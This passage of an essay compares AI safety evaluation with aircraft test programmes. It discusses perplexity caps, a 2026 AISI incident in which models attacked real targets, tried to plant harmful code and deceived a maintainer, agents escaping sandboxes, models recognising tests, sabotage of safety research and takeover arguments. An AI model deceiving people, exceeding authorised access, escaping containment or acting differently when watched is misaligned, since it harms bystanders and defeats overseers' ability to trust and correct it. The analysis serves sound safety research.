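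Each quick repair produces a slightly different system, and earlier test results may not apply to it. The X-62A's team could safely change so much code because they left unchanged the older system that can take control away from the AI. Few software agents have a comparable safeguard that stays the same while everything else changes.

Gradual release is the other main argument for optimism. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company doesn't expect to predict every problem from theory, so it also wants to test its systems in the real world and learn from each release. This is sensible, because hundreds of millions of users will ask for things that no tester thought of, and it is better to discover a fault while models are too weak to do much damage. But gradual release still lets some failures out of testing, in the hope that early ones will be small.

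That hope depends on each model behaving much like the one before. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI relies too heavily on this assumption. He thinks AI has already made several sudden jumps, and that trends in how models behave could reverse once they become capable enough. The behavior of aircraft such as the Skystreak could also change suddenly, but increasing speed in small steps still helped because the pilot could slow down again.

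### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

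This is envelope expansion for a whole industry, and it needs a gauge to tell companies how far out they are. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p. The average over a long text is the loss L, and

perplexity = e^L

A model that always gives the right word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

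Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives some of Kaplan's figures, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. The scores are Anthropic's measure of overall capability.

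| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Chuck Yeager's Mach meter also gave a misleading reading, but engineers could correct it with radar. Loss is harder to correct as a measure of capability, because reinforcement learning can add a little capability to one model and a lot to another.

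Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one word in 200 contains a Z, and that the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten. Its average loss rises by

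ln(100,000) / 200 = 0.058

so its perplexity goes up by about 6 percent, although it can still do nearly everything it could before.

Third, a badly chosen limit could make the behaviour it was meant to control more common. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

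Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. At constant perplexity, the capability of models that anyone can download still rose about half as fast as that of the best such models. If this also held for the leading companies, a year of progress under a cap would equal about six months of progress without one, with an uncertainty range of four to nine months. Ivanov warns that the result may well not carry over, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

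These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't rule out the proposal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and admitted that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear. The X-2's pilots similarly needed to know how high the nose was pointing as well as how fast they were going.

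The bigger weakness is enforcement. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Mel Apt's superiors gave him a speed limit close to the speed at which the X-2 could safely turn, but changed it before he flew.

Some AI companies have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well a model's goals match what people intend). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier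 model to improve later ones. NACA engineers similarly studied the X-1's records between flights, but they had a much clearer idea of what to look for than AI companies do.

### When a test reaches the outside world

American flight testers moved to the desert so that even an unexpected failure would hurt nobody on the ground. An AI agent with internet access isn't isolated in this way, because every connected computer is within reach.

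In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, found that AI failures during testing can reach the outside world. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing seven models on computer security challenges when, in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

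The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, out of the 43 in which AISI tested it. That is about one run in five, but it is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misbehaviour. Some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, to see what a model could do for a determined attacker. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means. The error doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, because it also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed.

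AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test.

AISI had a warning before the behaviour began. On 21 July, four days earlier, it published a study that found cheating in all of its cyber tests. In one test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. AISI says the model did no damage, but it had already acted outside the test. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. This is a failure of envelope expansion, because AISI kept using a limit it had set for less capable systems.

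Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face. According to Scientific American, a mistake during testing gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Like the spectators at Farnborough, the people at the affected companies had not agreed to take part in a test.

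The best reply is that particular test arrangements failed, and engineers know how to improve those. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but one thing in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as good science and thought the institute was right to disclose what had happened.

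AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It has adopted the principle that good containment should not depend on how the model behaves. The empty desert at Muroc similarly protected people on the ground whatever the aircraft did.

These changes should prevent most repetitions of the July incident. They can't remove the conflict between containing a test and learning from it, because a test with no access to anything real may not reveal what a model would do with that access. AISI also writes that in several cases only an alert person had prevented a worse outcome, and that human alertness would not reliably stop a more capable agent.

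Simulation can avoid part of the problem. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. The institute learned this without exposing a real software project to the model.

### When the model suspects a test

A simulation is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Models increasingly recognise that they may be in a test, and AISI is concerned that they change their behaviour as a result. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Flight testers never had this problem, because an aircraft cannot recognise a test. The Comet's cabin section did mislead de Havilland, but that was because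 of what engineers had done to it beforehand.

The figure of 96 percent is alarming, but it doesn't mean that 96 percent of the results are worthless. A model can consider a possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave the same anyway. Even if suspicion always makes a model behave well, the damage to the test depends on how often the model is also suspicious in real use. If s₁ is the share of tests in which it suspects a test and s₂ is the share of real tasks in which it does, the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate by a factor of

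(1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁)

With s₁ = 0.96 and s₂ = 0.2, the factor is 0.8 / 0.04, or 20. A model that misbehaved in 1 test in 1,000 would misbehave in 1 real task in 50. But if the model suspects a test just as often in real use, the factor is 1 and the test is accurate. Evaluators therefore need to know how often models suspect a test during ordinary work, and companies are in the best position to tell them.

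A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use, because it may see no reason to hold back against a target it thinks is fictional. AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 had understood in July that its targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes the institute's later replay of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the target was fictional is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

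The same study found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. This could mean that Anthropic had made its models safer, that the newer models were better at recognising tests, or both.

Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from September 2025, describes a method that trains models to reason about safety rules before they act. The training greatly reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

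AISI's tests in April 2026 gave reassuring results, but they are hard to interpret. The institute placed models partway through sabotaging safety research and checked whether they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of tests. Opus 4.7's result could be a real improvement, but the test alone can't establish that.

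One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. This is the strongest evidence that evaluators can keep models from recognizing a test. But it applies to the models of early 2026, and a more capable model may notice details that earlier ones missed. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. According to AISI, the agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

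Evaluators can also look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model that recognises tests could seem harmless until its release, and that outsiders need access to a model's internal workings to detect when it suspects a test without saying so. Evaluators can then alter those workings to suppress the suspicion during a test. If the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour was partly due to the test. The method is promising, but it depends on finding the right part of the model and on companies letting outsiders look for it.

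### Failures that allow no second attempt

The X-1 programme could lose an aircraft and carry on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers of superintelligence will not have that chance. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and this can give it goals that nobody intended and that testers may not notice.
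2. A system far more capable than people could pursue those goals at the cost of human lives, and people could not stop it. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win.
3. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to do this. The methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but once the probe is in space, they can't reach it to repair a fault they missed.

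Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, gave an influential reply to an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers may get only one attempt with a system that could take over, but argues that this doesn't rule out learning from earlier experiments and failures. He expects less capable systems to cause visible trouble first and to be able to help with safety research.

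The incidents of 2026 support Christiano's view that smaller failures come first. AISI described its own incident as the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and a careful person could still stop the model involved. The institute then replayed the failure and changed its methods.

But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument allows for warnings. They claim that methods that work on weaker systems may not work on one that can defeat its overseers, and no number of smaller failures can directly test whether they will. Test awareness also makes warnings less dependable, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could stop producing small failures while it is still dangerous.

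A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, as it was for the X-1. By the same calculation, 20 generations of models without an irreversible disaster would still be compatible with a roughly 1 in 7 risk of one from the next generation. This assumes the next generation is no more dangerous than the last, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Developers can get better evidence by studying near misses and understanding how models work.

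An AI failure can be hard to reverse even if it doesn't kill everyone. The great advantage of software is that it can be repaired quickly, but this works only while the developer controls every copy and people still want to fix it. According to Axios, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the example of a highly persuasive AI, where people might not stop the harm once it had begun because the AI would have persuaded them not to.

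The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If developers can keep a very capable system from acting on bad goals, for example by having other systems monitor it, they can survive some failures and learn from them. If they can't, they need confidence in their methods before the first attempt, and they could get it only from a theory that holds beyond the conditions they have tested. The X-2 gives some support to both sides. Its simulator was accurate at speeds where engineers had no flight measurements, so knowledge gained in safe conditions can sometimes be extended to dangerous ones. But the engineers didn't know they could trust the simulator until Apt's crash showed that it was right.
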